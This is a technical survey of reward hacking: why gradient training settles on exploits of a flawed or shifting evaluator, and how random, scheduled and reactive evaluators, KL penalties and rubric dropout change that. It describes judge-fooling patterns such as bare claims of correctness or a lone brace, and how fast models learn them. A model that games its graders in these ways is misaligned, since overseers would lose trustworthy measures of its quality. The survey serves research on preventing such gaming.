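# Learning against a changing evaluator: when shifting targets stop gradient training from settling on an exploit, and when they fail

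## Strategies, evaluators and three ways a target can shift

Machine learning, game theory and economics all study learning against a changing evaluator. A developer trains a decision rule by repeatedly scoring its behaviour and adjusting the rule slightly towards whatever scored well. The scoring is never perfect, and if it stays the same for long enough, the adjustments tend to move the rule towards exploiting some flaw in the scoring. A common proposal is to keep changing the scoring, so that exploiting any one flaw doesn't score well for long. *CARE* (2026), which presents a method for training language models against written criteria, describes updating the criteria during training, as the model starts to game them, as the "natural remedy". Whether the remedy works depends a good deal on how the scoring changes.

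### The parts of the problem

A strategy is a rule that maps situations to actions. It is called a policy in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains on scores. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is a response, and the strategy gives each possible response a probability. The evaluator turns the strategy's behaviour into the proxy score, which is the score used in training. It can be a rule, a judge model, an opponent or an auditor. The true score is the quality the developer wanted the proxy to measure, and an exploit is behaviour that earns a high proxy score without a high true score.

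Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, illustrate the gap with a cleaning robot. A house has three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner when clean, but the owner rewards the robot only for the attic. Cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it and the true score rank some pair of strategies in opposite order. They prove that, when every probabilistic strategy is allowed, a proxy is always hackable unless the two scores agree on every ranking or one of them is constant. The proof does not establish whether training will find the bad strategy, so *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a test closer to practice, under which hacking has occurred when a strategy optimised for the proxy has a lower true score than some baseline strategy.

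Exploits in language models can look silly. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and for story writing against reward models, which are networks fitted to human preferences. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end of training almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. These words do harm only when the habit of using them spreads to every context.

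Researchers usually can't compute the true score, so they estimate it with an evaluator that is too expensive to train on. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained against a cheap judge model and checked progress every 20 steps with a stronger judge that cost twenty times as much. If the cheap judge's score keeps rising while the stronger judge's score falls, the run has started to overoptimise.

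### An example with two exploits

Suppose a strategy can choose among three actions. Exploits A and B each pay 1 when the evaluator is not watching for them and −1 when it is. Honest work pays 0.3 in either case and is the only action with any true value. The evaluator can watch one exploit at a time: it watches A with probability q and B with probability 1 − q. The expected proxy scores are then

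- exploit A: (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q
- exploit B: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1
- honest work: 0.3

Honest work is at least as good as A when 1 − 2q ≤ 0.3, which means q ≥ 0.35, and at least as good as B when 2q − 1 ≤ 0.3, which means q ≤ 0.65. So honest work is the best reply exactly when the evaluator watches A with a probability between 0.35 and 0.65, with ties at the two ends. Below that interval the best reply is A, and above it the best reply is B. The width of the interval equals the payoff for honest work. If that payoff were 0.1, the evaluator would have to keep q between 0.45 and 0.55.

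A real evaluator has many more flaws than the two in this example, and nobody knows all of them.

### One step of gradient training

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reduce the training of language models on scores to a short recipe. Take a prompt x, sample M responses from the current strategy, have some external source score them, and turn each score into a weight. Then change the strategy's parameters θ by the amount

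$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\eta}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} Z_k \, \nabla \log \pi(y_k \mid x)$$

Here π is the strategy, y with index k is one of the sampled responses, and η is the step size. The gradient points in the direction that makes that response more likely. The weight Z, called the advantage, scales the step, and a negative weight reverses its direction. A common choice for Z is the response's score minus the average score of its group. REINFORCE (Williams, 1992) and GRPO, now common for language models, both use this step with different weights.

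In the example, with all three actions equally likely and the evaluator watching B, the average score is (1 − 1 + 0.3)/3 = 0.1, so a sample of A has an advantage of 0.9. The strategy computes each action's probability from a raw number called a logit. By the formula that *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) derives for such strategies, this one sample raises A's logit by 0.6η and lowers each of the other two by 0.3η, making A more likely.

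Each gradient step is computed to raise the score under the current evaluator, without accounting for how the evaluator will change before the next step. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out the standard derivation, in which the terms that describe the environment drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on θ. An opponent's replies within an episode still influence the step because they affect the episode's score.

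### Equilibrium, regret and two meanings of "converge"

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Suppose the evaluator in the example is a player who loses whatever the strategy earns, so the game is zero-sum. Honest work and an evaluator that splits its watching evenly between the two exploits then form an equilibrium, because switching to either exploit would earn 0 instead of 0.3, and the evaluator loses 0.3 whichever exploit it watches for.

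Regret is how much more the best fixed action would have earned than the learner did. Suppose a learner uses A for ten steps and the evaluator watches A in six of them, so the learner earns −2. Honest work throughout would have earned 3 and B would have earned 2, so honest work is the best fixed action and the regret is 5. Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best action at each step. The unwatched exploit would have earned 1 at every step, for a total of 10, so the dynamic regret is 12. A learner has "no regret" if its regret per step shrinks to zero as training goes on.

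The last iterate is the strategy at the end of training, and the time average is the average of all strategies used during training. If a learner plays A for the first half of a run and B for the second, its last iterate is B and its time average is an even mix of the two, even though it never played that mix.

Writers use "converge" for both the time average and the last iterate. Freund and Schapire (1999) showed that when both players of a zero-sum game have no regret, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, a classic result restated in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026). The result does not cover the last iterate. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) notes that the last iterate does not converge for several variants of one standard no-regret method, and *Learning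 in Time-Varying Games* (Duvocelle, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2018) points out that no-regret play may cycle forever at a fixed distance from equilibrium.

The last iterate also has a slower guaranteed rate of convergence than the time average. *The Harder Path* (2026) studies players in zero-sum games who see only their own payoffs. Over T steps, the error of the time average can shrink like 1/√T, but no method can guarantee that the last iterate's error shrinks faster than T^(−1/4). Halving the error therefore takes four times as many steps for the average and at least sixteen times as many for the last iterate.

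This matters in practice for a trained system, because a developer who releases the final version releases the last iterate. The average can also make the evaluator look more effective than it was. If it watches A through the first half of a run and B through the second, its average is 0.5, which is well inside the interval where honest work is best, even though honest work was not the best reply at any step.

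### Random, scheduled and reactive change

An evaluator is stationary if the same behaviour has the same expected score at every training step. Three of the ways an evaluator can change need separate treatment.

Random change means redrawing the evaluator from a fixed pool. Yang and colleagues do this with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model checks. At each training step, they drop a random share of the criteria (about 30% or 50% in their main runs) and score every response to a given prompt on the same remaining criteria.

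Scheduled change follows its own course whatever the strategy does. An evaluator that pays less at night than by day is a simple case.

In reactive change, the evaluator changes in response to the strategy's behaviour. In Baldo and colleagues' system, a second language model reads 32 of the strategy's recent responses every five steps, looks for habits that the reward model seems to score highly, and writes a penalty for at most one new habit at a time. A judge then subtracts 0.5 from a response's score for each active penalty that applies. DR Tulu, described in the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), likewise generates negative rules as new exploits appear in training.

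The term "non-stationary" hides the difference that matters most here, which is whether a target changes from the learner's point of view or only for someone who can see its hidden state. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) illustrates this with a bandit problem, in which a player chooses between two slot machines. The first pays out with probability 0.8. For the second, a coin flip at every step sets the probability to either 0 or 1. Someone who can see the coin sees the second machine keep changing, but to the player it always pays half the time. Under the usual definition, this problem can be classified as stationary or non-stationary, depending on what one counts as the reward distribution. Liu and colleagues propose calling a problem stationary if the distribution of rewards the player sees depends on which actions the player takes and not on when,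 which makes the coin-flip machine stationary. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) attributes part of the confusion to a difference in usage between fields. In probability theory, "nonstationary" refers only to differences one could predict in advance, such as night and day, whereas in the bandit literature it covers any hidden state that may vary.

In the running example, suppose one evaluator flips a fair coin at each step to decide which exploit to watch, while another watches A for a thousand steps and then B for a thousand. Both watch A half the time. With the coin-flipping evaluator, each exploit has an expected score of 0 at every step, and honest work is always best. But when the evaluator watches in blocks, one exploit scores 1 for a thousand steps in a row, so a strategy that adapts quickly can spend most of the run exploiting.

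Stationarity separates random change from the other two kinds. Separating scheduled from reactive change takes another distinction, from the theory of online learning. *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) defines an oblivious adversary as one that chooses its whole sequence of losses in advance, possibly at random, and an adaptive adversary as one that may choose each loss based on the learner's past actions.

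| Kind of change | Same expected score at every step? | Does the evaluator depend on past behaviour? | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Yes | No | A coin flip at each step picks the exploit to watch |
| Scheduled | No | No | A for a thousand steps, then B for a thousand |
| Reactive | Generally no | Yes | The exploit that the strategy used last |

The distinction also affects which measure of success makes sense. Dynamic regret is too harsh when the evaluator changes at random. Against the coin-flip evaluator, the best action at each step scores 1, but no learner can predict the coin, so none can expect to score more than 0.3. Even an ideal learner therefore accumulates an average of 0.7 dynamic regret per step indefinitely.

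Ordinary regret fails as a measure under reactive change. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, observe that it scores other actions as if the adversary would still have responded to the learner's original ones, which is impossible. Suppose an evaluator starts by watching B and then watches whichever exploit the strategy used last. A hundred steps of A earn 1 − 99 = −98. Against the same record of watching, B would have earned 98, so the regret is 196. But a strategy that actually used B would have kept the evaluator watching B and earned −100. Arora and colleagues propose policy regret, which compares the learner's total with what the best fixed action would have earned had the learner actually played it. Here that action is honest work, which earns 30, so the policy regret is 128.

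They also prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive adversary, since an adversary could punish the learner's first action forever. If the adversary remembers only a limited number of steps, the learner can repeat each action for longer than that memory and judge it by its average result. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) explains that limited memory helps because the adversary's response stops changing once the learner has held one strategy for as many rounds as the adversary remembers.

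### Why a learning opponent moves the target

A learner's target can move even when the rules of the game stay the same. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* that each player's best strategy depends on what the others do, so when the others learn, "the learning target moves". If an opponent randomises in a fixed way, the target stays still, and methods designed for a single learner suffice. Duvocelle and colleagues call change that comes from other players' learning implicit, to distinguish it from explicit change in the game itself.

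In the running example, the payoffs 1, −1 and 0.3 never change. Suppose the evaluator watches A with probability 0.3, and the strategy has therefore moved to A, which has an expected payoff of 0.4. If the evaluator responds by raising that probability to 0.7, A's expected payoff falls to −0.4 and B's becomes 0.4. The best reply switches from A to B because the evaluator has skipped the intermediate probabilities at which honest work would have been best. The evaluator also has a shifting target, because the exploit it should watch depends on what the strategy has just learned. An evaluator with its own interests may even collude with the strategy instead of opposing it, so that both gain at a third party's expense.

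Whether training settles and whether it leads to exploitation are separate questions. Against an evaluator that always watches B, training settles on A, which is an exploit. Against the coin flip, the expected score favours honest work at every step, so training can settle on honest work. Against long alternating blocks, a quick learner never settles, but it exploits the evaluator nearly all the time. Showing that a moving target prevents convergence therefore doesn't show that it prevents exploitation. Developers should mostly care about exploitation, since a strategy that varies a little around honest work is far better than one that settles on A.

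## How gradient training settles on a flaw in a fixed evaluator

In the simplest case, the evaluator never changes. If it checks for exploit A at every step of the running example, the reward is −1 for A, 1 for exploit B and 0.3 for honest work, and training eventually settles on B. The time this takes depends mostly on how often the strategy tries B at the start. If B is rare enough then, settling on it can take longer than any run a developer would pay for.

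### Where the steps stop

Training on sampled responses descends from Robbins and Monro's 1951 proposal to follow noisy gradients instead of exact ones. Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, gave a step count for such methods that doesn't assume convexity, which roughly means that the problem has a single valley. Earlier proofs relied on that assumption, which neural networks don't satisfy.

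They minimise a function f, which here is the expected proxy score with its sign reversed. They assume that f has a lower bound, that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, and that the sampled gradient is right on average with a variance of at most σ². With step size γ, the expected change in one step then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_{k+1})] \le \mathbb{E}[f(x_k)] - \left(\gamma - \tfrac{L\gamma^2}{2}\right)\mathbb{E}\|\nabla f(x_k)\|^2 + \tfrac{L\gamma^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

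The middle term is progress, and the last is the increase in f caused by noise. Over a whole run, total progress can't exceed the gap between f's starting value and its lowest possible value, plus the accumulated noise terms. With small enough steps, large gradients therefore can't persist. Getting the expected squared gradient below ε takes on the order of 1/ε² steps, compared with 1/ε without noise.

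The sum works only because the same f appears at every step. If the evaluator changes on a schedule or in response to the strategy, a gain under one version can be a loss under the next, and the argument no longer holds. Redrawing the evaluator from a fixed pool doesn't change f and only adds to σ². The guarantee applies to a version of the strategy picked at random from the run, not the last one.

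It also guarantees only a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, and that point need not be a good one. A strategy that always takes the same action has a zero gradient whatever reward that action gets, because training has no other action to compare it with.

Stronger results exist for bandits, where there is one situation and each action has a fixed average payoff. They concern softmax strategies, which turn logits into probabilities as in the running example. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) reviews the known result that such a strategy converges to the best action when trained with exact gradients. The error after t steps shrinks like 1/t, with constants that depend on the problem and the starting point. The paper then proves convergence for sampled gradients with a constant step size. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends this to any constant step size, however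 large: with probability 1, the algorithm never ends up sampling only one action forever, and the probability of every action worse than the best goes to zero. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves a similar result for strategies that compute their logits from features of the actions, provided those features meet certain conditions.

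"Best" in these theorems means the highest expected proxy score. With a flawed evaluator, this can be a bad outcome, and in the example training is guaranteed to end on B. But the guarantee applies only in the limit of infinitely many steps, so getting there could take a very long time.

### Why training ends on one action

In any one situation, a strategy's expected score is the average of the actions' payoffs, weighted by the probability of each action. This average can't exceed the largest payoff, and it equals that payoff only when the strategy assigns all its probability to the best action, or to several actions that tie for best.

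A strategy that splits its time evenly between B and honest work earns 0.65. Each percentage point of time moved from honest work to B adds another 0.007, including the last. Because the returns never diminish, the gradient doesn't reach zero at any mixture.

A small advantage is therefore enough for training to favor an exploit. If a fixed evaluator watches A with probability 0.34 instead of 0.35, A earns an expected reward of 0.32, compared with 0.3 for honest work, so the best strategy is always to use A. In a language model, prompts share parameters, so the network may not be able to pick the best action for each one separately. That can slow the shift toward the exploit or spread the exploit to prompts where it has no advantage.

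### How fast a rare exploit grows

Replicator dynamics, an equation from evolutionary game theory, is a convenient idealisation of the process. Each action's probability grows in proportion to itself and to its lead over the average:

$$\frac{dp_a}{dt} = p_a\,(s_a - \bar{s})$$

Here sₐ is the payoff of action a, and s̄ is the strategy's current average payoff. Subtracting one action's growth rate from another's cancels the average, so the log-odds between the two actions change at a rate equal to the difference in their payoffs.

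While A is watched, the log-odds of B against honest work grow by 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 per unit of time. Suppose B starts at 1% and honest work has nearly all the rest. The log-odds start at ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.6 and reach zero, an even split, after 4.6/0.7, or about 6.6 units. Another 6.6 units bring B to 99%. B's early growth is easy to miss because it is only about 0.7 percentage points per unit of time at the start, compared with 17.5 at the even split.

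Replicator dynamics describes rules that multiply each probability by a factor depending on its payoff. A plain gradient step on softmax logits behaves differently when an action is rare, because it moves each logit in proportion to how often the strategy takes that action. Leaving A aside, the log-odds of B then grow by 1.4p(1 − p), where p is the probability of B. Integrating both rules gives the time B needs to reach 50%:

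| Starting share of B | Replicator dynamics | Plain softmax gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1 | 9.5 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 77 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 723 |

The time units depend on step size, so times are comparable only within a column. Each tenfold reduction in the exploit's starting probability adds about 3.3 units to the wait under replicator dynamics, but multiplies the wait by eight to ten under the plain gradient. If the exploit starts at zero probability, it stays there under both rules.

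### Which exploit comes first

An audit of a real evaluator isn't enough to predict which of its flaws training will find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) give the best evidence so far on this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* They trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) on maths problems, with a judge model comparing its answers to a reference answer. Judges like this sometimes accept nonsense, such as a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:", or a bare claim that the answer is correct. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 families of such patterns.

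A pattern's exposure is the rate at which the untrained strategy produces it times the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it. Multiplying exposure by the 256 responses in each training step gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training. In one run, the first pattern to take over was a claim of authority, which the strategy initially produced in 2.1% of responses and the judge accepted 61% of the time, giving about 3.3 expected rewarded exploits per step. The judge accepted made-up explanations more often, 90% of the time, but they appeared in only 0.6% of responses, giving about 1.4 per step.

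The model produced these patterns on its own only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the researchers planted them by replacing some of the examples in a short round of fine-tuning before the main training. They planted each pattern in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples and rotated these percentages across three seeds, so that they could test the same flaw in the same judge with the pattern at three different frequencies. They completed 36 main runs of 300 steps with seven judges.

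Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern to take over was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six of them, and in five the first pattern had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest frequency. In six further runs, with only two patterns planted at a combined 3% to 3.8%, one pattern had the higher acceptance rate and the other the higher frequency. The pattern with higher exposure took over first in all six. Exposure has a smaller advantage in predicting which patterns get exploited at all. The judge's acceptance rate alone separates exploited from unexploited patterns nearly as well (0.937 against 0.974 for exposure, on a scale where 1 is perfect).

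A judge's overall accuracy did little to predict whether training would exploit it. Fine-tuning one judge in the study raised its balanced accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%, but also raised its acceptance of the lone brace from 13% to 63%. As a result, training on hard problems exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three seeds and the original in only one.

Before a pattern took hold, it had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded responses. If a takeover needs a roughly fixed number of rewards, the wait should shrink as one over exposure. That is what Lyu and colleagues found: on logarithmic scales, the slope of onset time against exposure was −1.03. This looks much more like the right-hand column of the table above than the middle one. They also tried a formula of the replicator type, in which the wait grows with the logarithm of the pattern's rarity, and it tracked the onset somewhat less well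 (a rank correlation of 0.73, against 0.84 in size for exposure). With 14 takeovers to go on, I wouldn't lean hard on the difference, but

 the practical stakes are large: if waiting time is inversely proportional to exposure, making an exploit ten times rarer buys ten times as many safe steps.

All the takeovers happened on hard problems, which the starting model solved once or twice in eight attempts. None happened on easy ones, which it solved five to seven times. The training method, GRPO, scores each response against a group of eight to the same prompt and divides by the group's spread. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, each accepted response gets an advantage of

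$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

A response gets 2.5 if it is the only one accepted in its group, but if seven are accepted, each gets 0.35. On hard prompts, an exploit is often the only response the judge accepts. The easy and hard problems also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

Exposure describes the starting strategy and predicts only the first takeover. In six runs a second pattern took over later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Early on, a pattern only has to beat the average response, which usually fails on hard prompts. Once the first exploit fills most of each group, the average rises to that exploit's own acceptance rate, and only a pattern with a higher rate can still gain. Training therefore does tend towards the highest-reward action in the long run, but only among the actions that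 the strategy still samples. In one run, a pattern with a higher acceptance rate had already dropped out of the responses, and the first exploit remained dominant.

Lyu and colleagues tested patching in four more runs, which repeated earlier ones with one pattern rejected by rule. Exploitation took hold in all four. In two runs they blocked the most accepted pattern, and the same pattern won as before. In the other two they blocked the previous winner, which delayed the first takeover by only 10 and 20 steps. Exposure correctly predicted the winner in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the predicted pattern had an acceptance rate of 30%, compared with 26% for the average response, so it gained almost nothing from being sampled.

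The study covers one small model and patterns the researchers already knew, whose frequencies they had deliberately raised. In the three control runs without planted patterns, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps.

### How the true score rises and then falls

In the running example, the true score falls from the first step because B replaces honest work, and only honest work has any value. Most real evaluators score ordinary responses correctly, so the true score tends to rise first and fall later.

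Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this curve on models of the GPT-3 generation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had this model label pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised strategies against each proxy and used the large model's score as the true score.

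They measured how far a strategy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting strategy, which is the average, over the new strategy's responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely each has become. With d as the square root of that divergence, and the starting score set to zero, the true score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

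The first formula is for sampling n responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, and the second is for reinforcement learning. The constants α and β depend on the proxy model and the method. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks:

- best-of-n: the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a true score of α²/(4β)
- reinforcement learning: the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a true score of β times that distance

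The gain falls to zero at twice the peak distance under the first formula and at about 2.7 times the peak distance under the second. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it at n = 60,000.

Larger proxy models had a smaller β, which moves the peak to a greater distance. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but peaked at nearly the same distance.

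Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy will score very long answers highly even where extra length has stopped helping. Random errors in the proxy can't explain why the true score falls instead of levelling off. If the proxy is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, selecting on the proxy partly selects for noise but still raises the true score on average.

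*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later tested the curve on methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the stand-in for the truth. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. This suggests that the rise and fall is robust, although the exact formula seems less so.

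Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far optimisation can usefully go given the data behind the proxy. Their model treats responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If K is the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that suit a given prompt, the gain in true score is at most

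$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

K appears in the bound because the best of N normal draws beats the average by about σ√(2 log N), and picking the best of N produces a divergence of roughly log N. The second term appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data contain no information about any others. A developer should therefore let K grow only with the logarithm of M. The bound levels off rather than falling, so it gives the maximum but doesn't explain the decline after the peak.

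The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain closely followed the square root of log M, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, log M itself fitted almost as well. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, but left policy training to future work.

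### When a proxy has nothing to hack

When every probabilistic strategy is allowed, the theorem of Skalse and colleagues almost entirely rules out a proxy that can't go wrong however hard training optimizes for it. The same conclusion holds if the set is restricted to strategies within any fixed distance of the best proxy score, or to nearly deterministic ones. Both restricted sets still have some volume, so a strategy can shift a little in every direction, and the theorem needs only that.

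Their cleaning robot example shows why. Suppose cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen is worth 1 each to the owner, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must choose a definite set of rooms, no set scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. That changes if the robot can randomise. Cleaning the attic and the kitchen is worth 2 to the owner and 1 on the proxy. Cleaning the attic and the bedroom with probability 0.6, and nothing otherwise, is worth 1.2 on both. The second strategy scores higher on the proxy but is worth less to the owner. Softmax strategies always randomise, so the theorem applies to them.

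With a finite list of strategies, some safe proxies differ from the true score. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this second theorem, which fails when the strategies' visit counts (how often each takes each action in each state) all lie on one line. The paper treats this exception as minor.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their standard may be too strict, and *Correlated Proxies* calls it "clearly too restrictive". Under this standard, a proxy fails if it gives a brilliant strategy a low score, even though training would be unlikely to find that strategy.

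### When training does not settle on an exploit

Reward hacking is not inevitable in a training run of finite length, although the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) calls it "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks". Training can miss an exploit, or stop before reaching it, for several reasons.

The strategy may never sample the exploit. A run of 300 steps with 256 responses each draws 76,800 responses, so an exploit with a probability of one in a million has about a 7% chance of appearing at all. A single appearance would also be far fewer than the hundreds of rewarded responses that came before each takeover in the loophole study. Longer runs weaken this protection, and earlier fine-tuning can remove it by making the exploit more common.

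Training may also stop before it settles on the flaw. The fit that Lyu and colleagues recorded before their later runs predicts the first takeover at about step 138 for an exposure of 2, so a developer could set a deadline in advance. The deadline should be earlier than the predicted step, because in the six runs with two planted patterns the takeover came at 62% to 73% of that step. For overoptimisation, training should stop when the true score peaks, and finding that peak requires a separate estimate of quality.

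A penalty for leaving the starting strategy can have the same effect. A common form subtracts β times the KL divergence from the expected score, where β is now the penalty's strength. The objective is no longer linear in the probabilities, and its maximum is a mixture in which each action's probability is its starting probability times exp(s/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the example, the log-odds of B against honest work end 0.7/β above their starting value. If B starts at 1%, it ends at about 4% when β is 0.5 and about 92% when β is 0.1.

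Under replicator dynamics the log-odds after time t are the starting value plus 0.7t, so in this example the penalty gives exactly the same strategy as stopping at t = 1/β. Gao and colleagues found that in practice their penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the true score available at a given distance, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. The penalty also holds back a real improvement as much as an exploit if the two are equally rare and equally rewarded. The loophole study used no penalty, so it doesn't show how many of its takeovers one would have prevented.

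The remaining condition is that the exploit earns less reward than honest work. Like a strong enough penalty, this keeps the exploit from taking over however long training runs. Whether the condition holds depends on the strategy as well as the evaluator. In the loophole study, honest attempts initially succeeded 17% of the time on hard problems and 76% of the time on easy ones. An exploit that a judge accepts 60% of the time would therefore earn more than honest attempts on the hard problems and less on the easy ones. Leaving out prompts that the strategy can't yet solve may thus protect a run without changing the judge. In the running example, though, an evaluator that always checks for the same exploit can't meet this condition.

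## Evaluators drawn at random from a fixed pool

An evaluator that always checks for the same exploit still rewards every other exploit. A developer can instead keep a pool of evaluators and draw one at random at each training step, with fixed probabilities throughout the run. Each evaluator has flaws, but training follows the average score across the pool, which can be much harder to exploit than any single evaluator's score.

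### Training on the average evaluator

Let J(θ; m) be the expected score of a strategy with parameters θ under evaluator m. The odds of drawing m don't depend on θ, so the average gradient equals the gradient of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_m[\nabla_\theta J(\theta; m)] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_m[J(\theta; m)]$$

The left side is the average direction of a training step, and the right side is the gradient of one fixed function, the score under the average evaluator. That function doesn't change during the run, so the convergence results for a fixed evaluator still hold, though the gradients are noisier. If one randomly drawn evaluator scores a whole batch, a larger batch doesn't reduce the noise from the draw, because every response shares it. Drawing a separate evaluator for each prompt lets that noise average out.

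In the running example, everything depends on the odds and on what a caught exploit scores:

| Pool | Exploit A | Exploit B | Honest work | Training ends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watches A half the time | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | Honest work |
| Watches A 70% of the time | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | B |
| Watches A half the time, but a caught exploit scores 0 instead of −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | A, B or a mix of them |

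If there is also an exploit C that no evaluator watches for, it scores 1 under every draw and wins in all three cases.

Drawing evaluators at random slows an exploit's growth even when the odds are badly chosen. When the evaluator checks for A 70% of the time, B beats honest work by an average of only 0.1, compared with 0.7 when the evaluator always checks for A. Under replicator dynamics, ignoring A, B then takes about 46 units of time to grow from 1% to 50%, instead of 6.6.

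Dividing scores by the spread of their group, as GRPO does, changes the target, which is still fixed but is no longer the plain average of the evaluators' scores. In a group that contains only exploit A and honest work, the division cancels the size of the difference between their scores, so A's advantage depends only on whether it scored above or below honest work. An evaluator that checks for A half the time then pushes A up as often as down, and by the same amount, even though A's average score is 0.3 lower. A harsher penalty wouldn't change this.

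### Better weights, or the lowest score

A developer could choose the odds deliberately. A minimax mixture is the set of weights that makes the best exploit as poor as possible:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{a}\ \sum_m w_m\, s_m(a)$$

Here w is the weight on evaluator m, and the maximum runs over the exploits a. In the running example, the best weights are an even split. Now suppose that A scores 2 instead of 1 when it isn't caught. An even split then gives A an average of 0.5, which is more than honest work scores. Watching for A 60% of the time lowers both exploits' averages to 0.2, so honest work scores higher. Computing those weights requires a list of the exploits and their scores, which real developers don't have. Drawing evaluators with equal odds gives a minimax mixture only by luck. Even the best weights don't help against C. They also fail when a caught exploit scores 0, because one of the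 two exploits then always averages at least 0.5.

Another option is to run every evaluator on every response and keep the lowest score. If one evaluator checks for A and another checks for B, both exploits score −1 whatever the weights. If a caught exploit scores 0 instead of −1, both still score less than honest work. Random draws can't reproduce this because they average the evaluators' scores, which lets a high score from one make up for a low score from another.

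The minimum still gives C a score of 1. It also takes more compute and wrongly rejects more good responses. If each of five evaluators independently rejects 10% of good responses, the average acceptance rate is 90%, but all five accept a good response only 59% of the time.

### Rubric Dropout

Yang and colleagues ran the most direct test of random draws. Their rubrics have about 30 weighted criteria each in medicine and 27 in science, and a response's reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge accepts. Each random subset of the criteria acts as one evaluator in a pool. The judge marks all the criteria in a single call, so dropping some requires no extra calls. The 16 responses to a prompt share the same subset because otherwise one could beat another just by facing easier criteria.

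Write w for the weight of criterion k, and δ for the difference between a response's verdict on that criterion and the group's average verdict. The response's advantage under the full rubric, before any rescaling, is u = Σwδ. If each criterion drops out independently with probability f, the advantage u(m) under the remaining criteria has

$$\mathbb{E}[u(m)] = (1-f)\,u, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[u(m)] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

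The average evaluator is therefore a scaled-down version of the full rubric, which the strategy was already exploiting. By this calculation, dropout adds noise but doesn't change where training should end.

The noise is larger relative to the mean when an advantage comes from fewer criteria. At f = 0.5, the standard deviation equals the mean for an advantage that comes from one criterion, but is only a quarter of the mean for an advantage spread equally over 16 criteria. Yang and colleagues suggest that this difference slows progress towards shortcuts that satisfy a single criterion, though they offer this as intuition rather than an established mechanism.

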